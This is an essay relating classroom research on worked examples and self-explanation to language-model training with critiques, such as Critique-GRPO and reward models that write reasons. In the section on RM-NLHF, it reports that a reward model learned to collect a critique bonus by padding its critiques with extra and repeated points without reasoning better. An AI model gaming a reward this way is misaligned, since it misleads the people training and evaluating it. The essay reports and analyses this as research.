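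But both gains disappeared when the test problems had a different structure. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know algebra as a limited number of schemas, and that they may need a lot of practice with a wider range of problems before they can extract general rules.

Varied examples can help students combine steps in new ways. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994), whose experiment Atkinson and colleagues also review, gave technical-school students six geometry problems, either all of one kind or a mix of two, and then tested them on problems that required new combinations of steps. Variety helped students who studied worked solutions more than it helped students who had to solve the problems themselves. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that variety adds to cognitive load and that students who don't have to search for a solution have more capacity to handle it.

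### The average effect in mathematics

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effects. The students ranged from primary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48, which would place the average student who got worked examples at about the 68th percentile of those who did not. The effect was medium-sized both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

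The effect was larger in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that included incorrect ones. The search view may explain this, since a student given an incorrect example has to do some searching to find the fault. But the studies may also have differed in other ways. Prompts to self-explain were associated with smaller effects, which is some evidence against the view that learners gain by explaining to themselves.

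### Worked examples against tutored practice

The main objection to this research is that unaided problem solving is a weak comparison. A student who gets stuck in class can usually ask for help, and tutoring software gives hints and corrects each step. If worked examples beat only unaided practice, that might just show that some help is better than none.

Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues answered this objection in *The worked-example effect* (2009), whose subtitle is "Not an artefact of lousy control conditions". They used a Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides students through problems with hints and feedback on each step. Some students used the standard program, and others used a version with faded worked examples, which leave more and more steps for the student to fill in. In the first experiment, the students with examples reached a comparable level of skill and understanding in less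 time. The second experiment replicated the time saving.

In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* (2014), McLaren, van Gog and colleagues compared four kinds of teaching in chemistry lessons at two American high schools. They randomly assigned 155 students to four groups, who all worked through the same ten problems about quantities in chemical reactions.

- Students with worked examples watched a video of each solution, 30 to 70 seconds long, and then picked the reason for each step from a menu.
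- Students with erroneous examples watched similar videos that contained one to four mistakes, which they had to find and fix.
- Students with tutored problems solved them with feedback on errors and up to five levels of hints per step, the last of which gave the answer.
- Students with untutored problems solved them alone.

| Group | Test score afterwards (out of 101) | Minutes on the ten problems | Mental effort (1 to 9) |
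|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 68.5 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Erroneous examples | 68.3 | 37.2 | 5.8 |
| Tutored problems | 71.1 | 62.4 | 6.1 |
| Untutored problems | 66.4 | 52.1 | 6.1 |

Test scores did not differ significantly, but the students with worked examples took less than a third as long as the tutored students. They also reported less mental effort, as cognitive load theory predicts.

The design may explain the equal scores. Students who got an untutored problem wrong then saw the correct solution and studied it for about 43 seconds on average, roughly as long as one of the videos. In effect, every group had worked examples. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which students learned only whether their work was correct. *The efficiency of worked examples compared to erroneous examples* (2015) reports that test results were again equal and that worked examples took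 48–69% less time than the other methods. The students who searched learned just as much, only more slowly, which is a problem for the stronger claim that searching leaves students with too little capacity to learn.

Other comparisons with tutoring have mostly had similar results. In *Comparing Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving* (2010), Weitz, Salden and colleagues taught confidence intervals to university students. On procedural questions, students who alternated between examples and tutored problems finished in 18 minutes on average and got 55% of the questions right on the later test. Students who had only tutored problems took 26 minutes and got 63% right. The difference in scores wasn't statistically significant, but with 72 students the experiment could have missed a real advantage for tutoring. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, students learned procedures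 better from tutoring alone and concepts better from examples alone. Weitz and colleagues also cite three studies from 2008 in which students with examples learned as much as tutored students in 21% less time.

Some studies do find a gain in learning itself. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (2010), Salden, Aleven and colleagues faded the examples according to each student's understanding. In both a laboratory and a classroom, students learned more this way than when the examples faded on a fixed schedule or when they only solved tutored problems. Weitz and colleagues mention other studies in which examples made no difference at first but improved scores on a delayed test.

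Compared with tutoring, worked examples reliably save time but only sometimes improve learning. This makes sense if hints also save students from searching. The time saved may not all have been search time, because solving a problem in the chemistry software also meant filling in many steps by hand. Salden, Koedinger and colleagues (2010), in *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, suggest that examples may help partly because they give novices the information they need more quickly. This explanation doesn't depend on working memory being overloaded.

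The size of the gain also depends on how speed is measured. In the chemistry experiment, students with examples and students with tutoring worked through the same ten problems and did about equally well. Machine-learning researchers measure speed by the number of training examples, and by that measure the gain would be zero.

### When every attempt fails

A language model trained by reinforcement learning can also get stuck searching. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's average. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones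 get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics questions. Its performance levelled off after about 120 training steps, and training on eight times as many questions did not improve it significantly. The trained model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions.

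The researchers then showed the model its failed answers to these questions, along with a comment, and asked it to try again. When the comment only marked the solution as incorrect, the model solved 7% of the questions. Adding the correct final answer made no difference, presumably because the model still had to find the steps that lead to it. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55%, though the researchers judged only 60% of those critiques valid.

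### How Critique-GRPO uses a critique

Critique-GRPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this finding, works in three steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a question. A reward system gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and a critique. The critique is either a fixed sentence or a step-by-step assessment by a language model.
2. If every answer is wrong, the policy rereads the question together with each failed answer and its critique, and writes a refined answer. The algorithm adds some of these refinements to the group, choosing correct ones first. If at least one of the original answers is correct, it skips this step.
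3. The algorithm calculates advantages over the whole group and updates the policy.

Suppose seven answers fail and one refinement succeeds. The average reward is 1/8, so the refinement gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed answer gets −0.125. The policy can now learn from a question that would otherwise have given it no training signal.

In the update, the algorithm treats the refinement as an answer to the question alone, so the policy learns to produce it without the critique. The refinement may contain steps that the policy would rarely write by itself, and ordinary training changes the probability of rare steps slowly. The researchers therefore give more weight to unlikely tokens. They replace the usual probability ratio with p/(p + γ), where p is the policy's current probability for a token and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 increases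 this value from 0.33 to 0.50, while raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it by less than 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 mathematics questions and tested them on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
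| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, with the correct final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The paper's headline improvements of 15 to 21.6 points for Qwen models are over models without this training. The best version of Critique-GRPO scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on one model and 4.5 points higher on the other.

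About half of that gain came without any explanation. Training with the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect" raised accuracy by 3.4 and 2.3 points. That sentence carries no more information than a reward of 0, so it rules out nothing new, and the elimination view can't explain this increase. The search view can, because a second try with the failed answer in view sometimes succeeds, and one success is enough to restart learning. The extra computing for the second try may also matter, although total training time rose by only 2% and 6%.

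Some of the improvement has nothing to do with feedback. On the smaller model, removing a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point raised the average by 1.5 points. Adding a randomly chosen refinement then raised it by 0.6 points, choosing correct refinements by another 0.7, and giving more weight to unlikely tokens by another 3.1. The last two changes work on refinements that the policy wrote in response to critiques, so the 0.6 points alone don't measure the value of language feedback. Still, finding a good answer seems to be of limited use unless the training algorithm makes the policy learn from it.

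The fairest measure of what explanations add is the difference between a step-by-step critique and the bare "incorrect", with everything else the same. The critique's advantage was 2.5 points on the smaller model and 2.2 on the larger one. The smaller model's figure depends heavily on two short mathematics tests, of 40 and 30 questions, where five more correct answers in total account for 1.8 of the 2.5 points.

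Two further experiments with Qwen3-8B suggest that having a successful attempt matters more than where it comes from. When a weaker model wrote the refinements, the average was 65.6%, still above GRPO's 63.8%. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers, it reached 68.1%, almost as high as with another model's critiques. But the critiques' content still matters, since performance got worse when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" to reverse the conclusions.

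Critique-GRPO may also need fewer questions. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics, trained with this method on 4,000 questions, beat a version that other researchers had trained on 46,000, more than 11 times as many, with numerical rewards for intermediate steps. That ratio may overstate the saving, because the other version might have done nearly as well with fewer questions. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, training on numerical rewards levelled off early.

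Searching causes different problems for students and models. It takes up a student's working memory even when it succeeds, whereas a policy trained with GRPO learns from successful searches and has trouble only when every attempt fails.

### What a reward model has to search for

Critique-GRPO trains a policy. Whether a reward model has any search to be saved depends on the kind of training.

A scalar reward model trained on preference labels doesn't search this way. It can learn without first finding the right verdict, because the label determines which score should rise. A generative reward model that imitates reference critiques doesn't search either, since the reference supplies the correct next word at each step.

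A generative reward model trained by reinforcement learning has to search, because it learns only from critiques it has written itself. Finding the right verdict is fairly easy when there are only two answers to choose from. If the model wrote eight critiques and guessed each verdict independently, all eight would be wrong for only one pair in 256. In practice the critiques resemble one another, so the model could still pick a long, neat but wrong answer in all eight.

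Sound reasoning is harder to find. Suppose all eight critiques reach the right verdict, but only two for good reasons. If the reward depends on the verdict alone, each critique gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair, even though six critiques contain faulty reasoning. The model has to find sound reasoning by trial and error, and the reward doesn't indicate when it has succeeded.

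Human critiques can shorten this search. Wang, Wang and colleagues give a bonus to critiques whose arguments match a human's. If the bonus were 0.5 and the two sound critiques earned it, the average reward would be 1.125, so the sound critiques would get an advantage of +0.375 and the others −0.125. When every verdict is wrong instead, *EnGRICH* gives the model the key points and lets it try again, much as Critique-GRPO does for a policy. This argument follows from how the training works, and the results for Critique-GRPO don't show how much a reward model's search would be shortened.

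The search view therefore can't explain the ratio of 18 that Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues found with scalar reward models. The critiques in that study saved the models from finding the fault in an answer. But the models also had critiques during the test, so part of the higher accuracy may come from help with each judgment rather than from faster learning.

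## The view that learners gain by explaining to themselves

Supporters of this view think that a comment or worked example helps because learners explain it to themselves and, while doing so, work out things it doesn't state. A student told only that step three of their algebra is wrong might work out that they should add 10 to both sides to cancel the −10. On this view, the comment helps the student solve the next equation by prompting that inference.

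If this view is right, asking students to explain should help even when they get no new information. Students who come up with an explanation should also learn more than students who read the same explanation.

### Good and poor solvers in physics

The evidence begins with a 1989 study in which Chi and colleagues recorded eight college students learning mechanics. The students read the prose sections of a physics textbook, studied three worked examples while saying whatever they understood, and then solved the problems at the end of the chapter. Textbook examples often list steps without reasons, such as treating the knot where several ropes meet as the object whose forces have to balance. To use that step elsewhere, a student has to work out why the knot was a good choice.

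A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994), reports that the four better solvers in the original study got 82% of the problems right on average and had produced 15.3 explanations per example. The four weaker solvers got 46% right and had produced 2.8. The better solvers' explanations often added when and why a step applies.

The study had eight students and sorted them by their results, so it can't show that explaining caused the better scores. Able students might both explain more and solve more. Other laboratories found the same correlation in programming, electricity and magnetism, and algebra word problems, but their findings are open to the same objection.

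### Asking students to explain

In the 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues gave eighth-grade students, most of them about 13, a textbook passage of 101 sentences on blood circulation. They asked 14 students to explain each sentence after reading it and another 10 to read the passage twice. All the students took the same kind of test before and after.

| Result | Asked to explain | Read twice |
|---|---|---|
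| Gain on all questions | 32 points | 22 points |
| Gain on the hardest questions | 22.6 points | 12.5 points |
| Reached a correct model of circulation | 8 of 14 | 2 of 9 |
| Average study time | 2 h 5 min | 1 h 6 min |

The hardest questions required an inference that wasn't in the passage. One was why the pulmonary vein, which carries blood from the lungs to the heart, has no valve. The passage says that valves stop blood from flowing backwards, but the student has to infer that the trip to the lungs and back is short enough for the heart's pressure to be sufficient without a valve. The third row excludes one student who had the correct model at the start.

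Within the group that explained, the students who explained most also understood most. The top four made 87 inferences each on average, and all of them ended with the correct model. Only one of four students who averaged 29 inferences did. This is again a correlation, but prior ability doesn't seem to account for the benefit of the prompts, since the five highest and five lowest scorers on a standard achievement test both gained about 30 points.

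Extra study time could explain the difference between the groups. The experimenter also asked at 22 places what a part of the body was for, and many of the hardest test questions depended on functions that the passage left out. The students who read the passage twice did not get these prompts, so they may have done worse partly because nobody pointed them to what mattered.

### Three ways that explaining could help

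First, explaining could help by filling gaps in the material. The passage on circulation stated the functions of only 11 of the 22 parts it described. Students who explained a lot and students who explained little were equally good at naming the stated functions. Of the 11 unstated ones, students who explained a lot got 10.5 right on average, and those who explained little got 7.8. The physics textbook had similar gaps. According to a later analysis that Chi and colleagues cite, it presented only 50–60% of the rules students needed for the problems, and missing rules were the only type of error that clearly separated the students who explained a lot from those who explained little. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, which analyses the same physics data, likewise concludes that students' explanations produced general knowledge that completed their partial understanding of the principles.

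Chi and colleagues point out that the parts of a system like the circulation are related in so many ways that a text leaving learners no gaps to fill would be absurdly long. Also, an explanation that one student needs may be obvious to another.

Explaining can also repair a person's mistaken mental model, or internal picture, of how something works. One boy in the 1994 study first believed that blood flows from the heart to the lungs and from there straight to the rest of the body. When he read that blood returns from the lungs to the heart, he explained that it has to go back to the heart before it goes anywhere else, so it gets pumped a second time. Putting the sentence into his own words brought it into conflict with his earlier belief.

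Chi and colleagues think that self-explanation works best in small pieces. They contrast it with a case from another researcher's work, in which a student had read about blood clots. When asked how a cut heals, the student gave the textbook account of platelets and scabs. When asked for their own theory, the student said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. Each account was complete, so learning the textbook one had not displaced the student's earlier one.

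About a quarter of the self-explanations in the circulation study were wrong, as in the physics study, but the errors didn't seem to harm learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation puts a belief into words, which the next few sentences of the text may then contradict. This works only if the student goes on to read correct text. Chi and colleagues also doubt whether it works for ideas like force and heat, where students often start with the wrong kind of concept and fit new information into it.

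The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and her colleagues offer a different account. They argue that explaining makes people look for a general pattern that covers the case in front of them. In their experiments, people learned to sort unfamiliar objects into two categories. Those who had to explain why each object belonged to its category more often found a subtle rule that fitted every object, rather than an obvious one that fitted most.

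Looking for patterns can also mislead learners. When the broad pattern had exceptions, people who explained learned the categories less well, because they kept applying the pattern where it failed. An algebra student who explains three examples that all happen to require adding a constant to both sides might conclude that this is always the right step. Filling gaps and repairing mistakes would not produce this kind of error, so the error is good evidence that the search for patterns is a separate mechanism.

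### The average effect of prompts

Bisra and colleagues (2018) conducted a meta-analysis of 69 effects from 64 research reports, with 5,917 participants. Every study compared learners who were told or prompted to self-explain with learners who were not. The average effect was g = 0.55, which would place the average prompted learner at about the 71st percentile of the comparison group. The table gives some of the detailed results from *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), by Clearing House Unterricht, a German service that reviews education research for teachers.

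| Studies | Average effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Learners studied a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Learners solved problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Learners studied worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| Comparison group got no extra explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Comparison group got an instructor's explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Comparison group used another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |

The fifth row shows whether producing an explanation is better than receiving one. According to the coverage hypothesis, self-explaining helps only because it adds content that a teacher could have supplied. A teacher's explanation should then work equally well, or better, since students' own explanations are often incomplete. The average of 0.35 in favour of self-explaining counts against this hypothesis, although it is based on only six effects.

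An older review of 19 studies of group work, which Chi and colleagues cite, found that students who gave detailed explanations to their classmates tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations had few clear benefits. But students who already understand the material are more likely to explain it, so the experiments are better evidence.

Learners still seem able to get a good part of the benefit from reading a teacher's explanation. The effect of self-explaining was about half as large relative to a teacher's explanation as it was relative to no extra explanation. These averages come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

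What students have to explain also matters. Prompts that asked them to define or elaborate a concept had an average effect of 0.87, while prompts about their own planning or performance averaged 0.19, which was not statistically different from zero. The lower average comes from only three effects, but the difference makes sense if the gain comes from making inferences about the subject, since students can describe how they planned their work without making any.

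The high figure for text fits the idea that learners explain to themselves to fill gaps, because a textbook passage usually leaves more unsaid than a step-by-step solution. However, the difference between types of task was not statistically significant, and a few unusual studies may explain part of it. Six studies from East Asia had an average effect of 1.91, compared with 0.53 in North America and 0.48 in Europe. Almost all six had learners study a text and gave the comparison group nothing extra, so they raise both the average for text (0.79) and the average for studies with that kind of comparison group (0.67).

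### Gains in mathematics, and how long they last

In *Promoting Transfer* (Rittle-Johnson, 2006), 85 children aged 8 to 11 worked on problems such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many children of that age think the equals sign means "work out the total" and answer 15 or 20 instead of 10. Rittle-Johnson taught some children a correct procedure and asked the others to invent one. Within each group, some then had to explain how and why a given answer was right or wrong.

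The children who explained were better at these problems and at unfamiliar ones that required them to adapt the procedure. They still had the advantage two weeks later, whether or not they had been taught the procedure. But they did no better on questions about the meaning of the equals sign. Their explanations were mostly vague or descriptions of what to do, and they rarely said why it worked.

In two later experiments, the researchers first taught children what the equals sign means, and prompts to explain then made no difference. Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017) suggest in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* that the teaching had already supplied the inferences children would otherwise have made themselves. This fits the idea that explaining helps learners fill gaps, and it limits the claim that producing an explanation is always better than hearing one.

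Their meta-analysis of mathematics studies found small to moderate gains in solving familiar problems, adapting procedures to new ones, and understanding concepts on tests taken straight after the lesson. They found much less evidence that the gains last or that they occur in ordinary classrooms. In one set of experiments they include, undergraduates trained to explain mathematical proofs to themselves outperformed other students by about one standard deviation in two experiments outside the classroom, but the two effects in a classroom were only 0.41 and 0.35 standard deviations.

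The meta-analysis covers only published articles, which may inflate the average effect. But students in the comparison groups were free to explain things to themselves, and some probably did. The studies measure what a prompt adds to what students already do, so they could understate the value of self-explanation.

### Why prompts may do less for worked examples

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* concluded that adding self-explanation prompts to worked examples may not be worthwhile, because the examples had smaller effects in studies that included the prompts. This is a problem for the self-explanation view, since the researchers describe such prompts in their conference poster as a way to get students to connect the procedure with the concepts behind it.

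The finding does not necessarily contradict the gain of 0.36 that Bisra and colleagues report for worked examples, because the two results come from different comparisons. Bisra and colleagues compared learners who received prompts with learners in the same study who did not. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues compared worked examples with other kinds of practice, then checked whether the advantage was larger in studies that used prompts. Their result could therefore reflect other differences between the studies.

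Suppose examples alone have an effect of 0.5 in laboratories and 0.2 in classrooms, and adding prompts in a classroom raises the effect to 0.35. If studies with prompts take place mostly in classrooms and studies without them mostly in laboratories, the studies with prompts will have smaller effects on average even though the prompts help. Incorrect examples could distort the comparison in a similar way. Studies that included them also had smaller effects, and they may often come with prompts because they make little sense unless the student has to find or explain the error.

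The subject matter is a less likely reason. Learning and the Brain, which runs conferences for teachers, notes on its blog that most of the studies concerned algebra and geometry in middle and high school. But in the mathematics studies that Bisra and colleagues reviewed, the average effect of prompts was 0.44, not far below the average across all their studies.

Prompts could also fail because students explain badly. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues suggest that prompts may bring up mistaken prior knowledge that interferes with learning. In some support of this, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found larger gains when students had help with explaining, either training or a structured response such as a list of explanations to choose from. The wrong explanations in the circulation study seemed harmless, but those students still had dozens of correct sentences to read, which could reveal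 their mistakes. A student who misexplains the last line of a worked example may never discover the error.

Another possibility is that prompts overload novices. A worked example frees working memory by sparing them the search for a solution, but producing an explanation uses some of that memory. Two experiments in the same meta-analysis suggest that prompts can at least divert attention. In one, on probability, prompts improved one outcome by 0.84 and worsened another by 0.21. In the other, on geometry proofs, they improved one outcome by 0.42 and worsened another by 0.77. Students in both experiments had structured help with their explanations, so poor explanations are less likely to account for the losses. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues recommend prompts that don't draw attention away from other important content.

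The direct comparisons by Bisra and colleagues are better evidence about prompts than the difference Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues found between studies. Prompts therefore probably help students who study worked examples a little on average and set them back in some cases. But the average benefit is too small and uncertain to show that self-explaining is the main reason worked examples help.

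### Writing a critique before the verdict

A generative reward model may benefit in a similar way from writing a critique before its verdict. It produces text one token at a time, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token. A fact it works out early in the critique can therefore influence the verdict.

In the algebra example, the model might test answer B by putting x = −2 into the original equation. The left side comes to −16 and the right side to 4, so B is wrong. Neither answer contains this calculation, so the model has filled a gap much as a student would. If the critique had begun by praising B's neat layout, the mismatch would also give the model a reason to revise its assessment. A scalar reward model has to score the answer without writing down any intermediate results.

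Students explain while they study but usually don't explain aloud during the test. A generative reward model writes critiques in both training and testing, so its test accuracy doesn't show how much it has learned from training. The same is true of a model given critiques at test time. The closest equivalent of the classroom result would be a model that practised writing critiques and afterwards judged better without them.

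Reinforcement learning comes closer to learning from self-explanation, because the model's own critiques change its parameters. But if the reward depends only on the verdict, the model also learns from wrong explanations that happen to reach the right verdict.

### Generative and scalar reward models compared

Researchers first got written judgments around 2023, by prompting general-purpose chat models. In 2024, methods such as Critique-out-Loud trained reward models to write critiques. Since 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning on preference labels, as in RM-R1 and RRM. In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared several of these models with scalar reward models and with their own method, RM-NLHF, which also rewards good critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

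| Reward model | Kind | Size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | Scalar | 8 | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70 | 71.8% |
| RM-R1 | Generative, rewarded for the verdict | 7 | 57.6% |
| RM-R1 | Generative, rewarded for the verdict | 32 | 70.4% |
| RM-NLHF | Generative, rewarded for verdict and critique | 7 | 63.4% |
| RM-NLHF | Generative, rewarded for verdict and critique | 32 | 73.0% |

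Among the small models, the scalar one was clearly the most accurate, so writing reasons does not guarantee better judgment. The generative models improved much more with size. RM-R1 gained almost 13 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, while the larger scalar model was only about 3 points ahead of the smaller one. At 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF beat a scalar model more than twice its size, but RM-R1 did not.

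The scalar and generative models started from different language models and trained on different data, so comparing them can't establish that a model has to be fairly capable before its explanations help it. The two scalar models also came from different developers, so the 3-point difference doesn't measure the effect of size alone. To find out what the writing contributes, researchers would have to train the same starting model on the same labels twice, once to write before judging and once to give a score directly.

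In Ye and Benton's story experiments, reasoning in writing helped a reward model little when it had no training from the expert, which is another reason for caution. Explaining can help a model use what it already knows about good stories, but it can't by itself reveal what a particular expert prefers.

### When the verdict is right and the reasons are not

Wang and colleagues found that 26% to 44% of correct verdicts came from flawed critiques, a problem RM-NLHF is meant to address. When they checked mathematics problems in the same way, correct answers with faulty reasoning were very rare. They attributed this to mathematics problems having many more possible answers.

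The percentages depend on what counts as flawed. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, compare each critique with a human's critique of the same pair, and treated low overlap as a flaw. They tested versions of this method on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Comparing only the main arguments gave results that agreed with their labels in 92% of cases. When Gemini judged the critiques without seeing the human's, agreement fell to 73%, and with GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, it was only 49%. A critique that finds a real fault the human didn't mention could count as flawed, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

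In training, GPT-5-mini measured the overlap with the F1 score, which is twice the number of matching points divided by the total number of points in both critiques. If a human and the reward model each make three main points about the algebra pair and two match, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. If only one matches, it is 0.33. A critique earns the bonus only if F1 is above 0.5, and the developer can set the bonus anywhere up to 1, which is the reward for a right verdict. Output in the wrong format gets −1. A critique with a wrong verdict gets no bonus because its reasons are almost always flawed too. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%.

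The reward model learned to earn the bonus without reasoning better. In an early version, the bonus depended only on how many of the human's points the critique covered, so the model learned to write too many points. F1 penalises this because every extra point increases the total. In longer training runs, the model then began to repeat the same point, so the researchers told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition.

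### Extending human reasons to other pairs

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. Giving the bonus just for those pairs worked worse than giving no bonus. Wang and colleagues think the two kinds of reward conflicted, because a critique of the same quality could receive a higher reward on one pair than on another.

They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would receive when compared with a human's. MetaRM learned from the pairs with human critiques and supplied the reward for the rest. They kept training it because the reward model's critiques changed during training and a fixed MetaRM became less accurate. In an experiment where half of the pairs had human critiques, the reward model did about as well as one trained with human critiques for all of them.

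All the human critiques came from one general-purpose collection, HelpSteer3, but rewarding good critiques improved accuracy on all seven tests, which included creative writing and following instructions. This is some evidence that the model learned more than human opinions on particular pairs.

### What the reward for good reasons adds

The cleanest comparison for RM-NLHF is with a model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data but rewarded only for its verdict. At 7 billion parameters, the verdict-only model averaged 61.6%. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. RM-NLHF beat RM-R1 by 5.9 points, but the verdict-only model beat RM-R1 by about two thirds as much, so that part of the lead must come from other differences in data or training.

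The reward models differed more when used to train policies. The researchers trained a policy against each of the two 7-billion-parameter models for 100 steps and had four language models compare the policies' answers. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of the comparisons, lost 39% and tied the rest. Its answers were also shorter, so it didn't win by writing more.

In another test, the reward models had to choose the best of eight answers that a fixed model had written to each problem. On programming problems, a single answer taken at random succeeded 77% of the time. Choosing with RM-NLHF raised the success rate to 86%, while choosing with the verdict-only model lowered it to 75%. On mathematics problems, RM-NLHF raised the rate from 62.9% to 67.6%, and the verdict-only model raised it to 66.0%.

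The critiques also changed. RM-NLHF used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, and general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. A larger vocabulary doesn't prove better reasoning, but Wang and colleagues also found that RM-NLHF gave fewer flawed critiques when its verdicts were correct than other models of similar size did. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the critiques, it solved 87% of the programming problems with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82% with the verdict-only model's.

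These results favour the idea that a reward model judges better when its reasons are sound. They are weaker evidence that it gains by explaining to itself, because both models wrote critiques and only one learned from human ones. The bonus reflects which faults a person considered important, and a preference label does not, so the elimination view predicts the same improvement. RM-NLHF resembles a student whose teacher marks their explanations against a model answer, whereas the students in the circulation study had only a request to explain and the next sentence of the textbook.

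## The view that the gain comes from extra time, computing or a stronger teacher

In the circulation study, the students who explained each sentence learned more than those who read the text twice, but they also spent about an hour longer on it. On the sceptical view, most gains from natural language feedback have ordinary causes like this extra time. A student who gets comments may simply study for longer. A reward model may compute more before it answers, or it may learn from a stronger model whose verdicts alone would have taught it just as much. If so, the gain should shrink towards zero as researchers equalise the learner's time, the computing, the teacher's knowledge and the cost of each comment.

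### Self-explanation against extra practice

McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, tested this with 69 children with an average age of 8.8. The children learned a procedure for problems such as 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8 and then practised it. The researchers told them the correct answer after each problem. One group solved six problems. A second group solved the same six and, after each, explained how other children might have got a right and a wrong answer, and why each was right or wrong. A third group solved twelve problems without explaining, to make up for the time the second group spent on explanations.

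| Group | Children | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Six problems | 17 | 6.3 minutes |
| Six problems with explanations | 21 | 14.3 minutes |
| Twelve problems | 31 | 12.0 minutes |

The children who explained did better on concepts and procedures than those who solved the same six problems. Their advantage over the children who solved twelve was smaller and not statistically significant. It was largest in judging whether equations such as 8 = 3 + 5 are valid and in adapting the procedure to new problems, where the p-values were 0.061 and 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers calculated that the study had less than an even chance of detecting differences of that size, so explaining may well be somewhat better than extra practice.

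Time alone doesn't explain the result either. The children who solved twelve problems scored only slightly higher than those who solved six, and the difference was not significant. If time were the explanation, they should have beaten the six-problem group by about as much as the explainers did.

Other experiments of this kind had conflicting results. In one of the studies where children first learned what the equals sign means, the comparison group solved twice as many problems, and prompting children to explain did not help. In a geometry course, high-school students who gave a reason for each step learned more than students who practised for the same time. The students who gave reasons could look them up in a glossary, and the software told them whether their reasons were right. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues put the advantage at 0.61 standard deviations in that experiment, and at 1.31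 in an earlier one where the times were not equal.

### The same hour counted in two ways

In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) fixed the time at 60 minutes. They recruited 92 people online to practise calculus with software that told them whether each answer was right and offered hints. After each correct answer, some participants chose a reason for it from a menu. Others wrote an explanation, which a language model marked and commented on. If two attempts fell short, it showed them a good explanation.

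| Group | Problems solved in the hour | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 58.9 | 9.4 points |
| Chose a reason from a menu | 43.8 | 5.9 points |
| Wrote explanations and got comments | 16.9 | 9.3 points |

The differences in gain were not significant, so writing explanations brought no advantage on the test per hour. It did make learning about 3.5 times as efficient per problem. By that measure, the usual one in machine learning, this experiment would be a success for language feedback.

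The group that wrote explanations did better on one kind of question, problems that left out information students needed for a definite answer. Its explanations of those problems scored 11.9 points higher than the practice-only group's. But these participants had spent the hour writing explanations for a language model that marked them on the same scale, so they may have learned to write better explanations without understanding more. When they only had to choose the right answer to the same problems, their advantage was 9.3 points and not significant. They had also both written explanations and received comments, and Chen and colleagues say that separating the two would require a group that received only comments.

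### What equal time does to the average effect

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the effect of self-explanation was smaller in mathematics studies that matched study time. They found no significant difference and concluded that explaining makes learning more effective, beyond giving students more time on the task. However, their estimates are imprecise. Matching time was associated with effects 0.34 lower for procedures, 0.22 lower for concepts and 0.33 higher for adapting procedures to new problems. The average effects were only 0.28, 0.33 and 0.46, respectively, so the data can't rule out that equal time removes much of the benefit for procedures and concepts. The researchers also had to judge whether the times were comparable when a study didn't report them.

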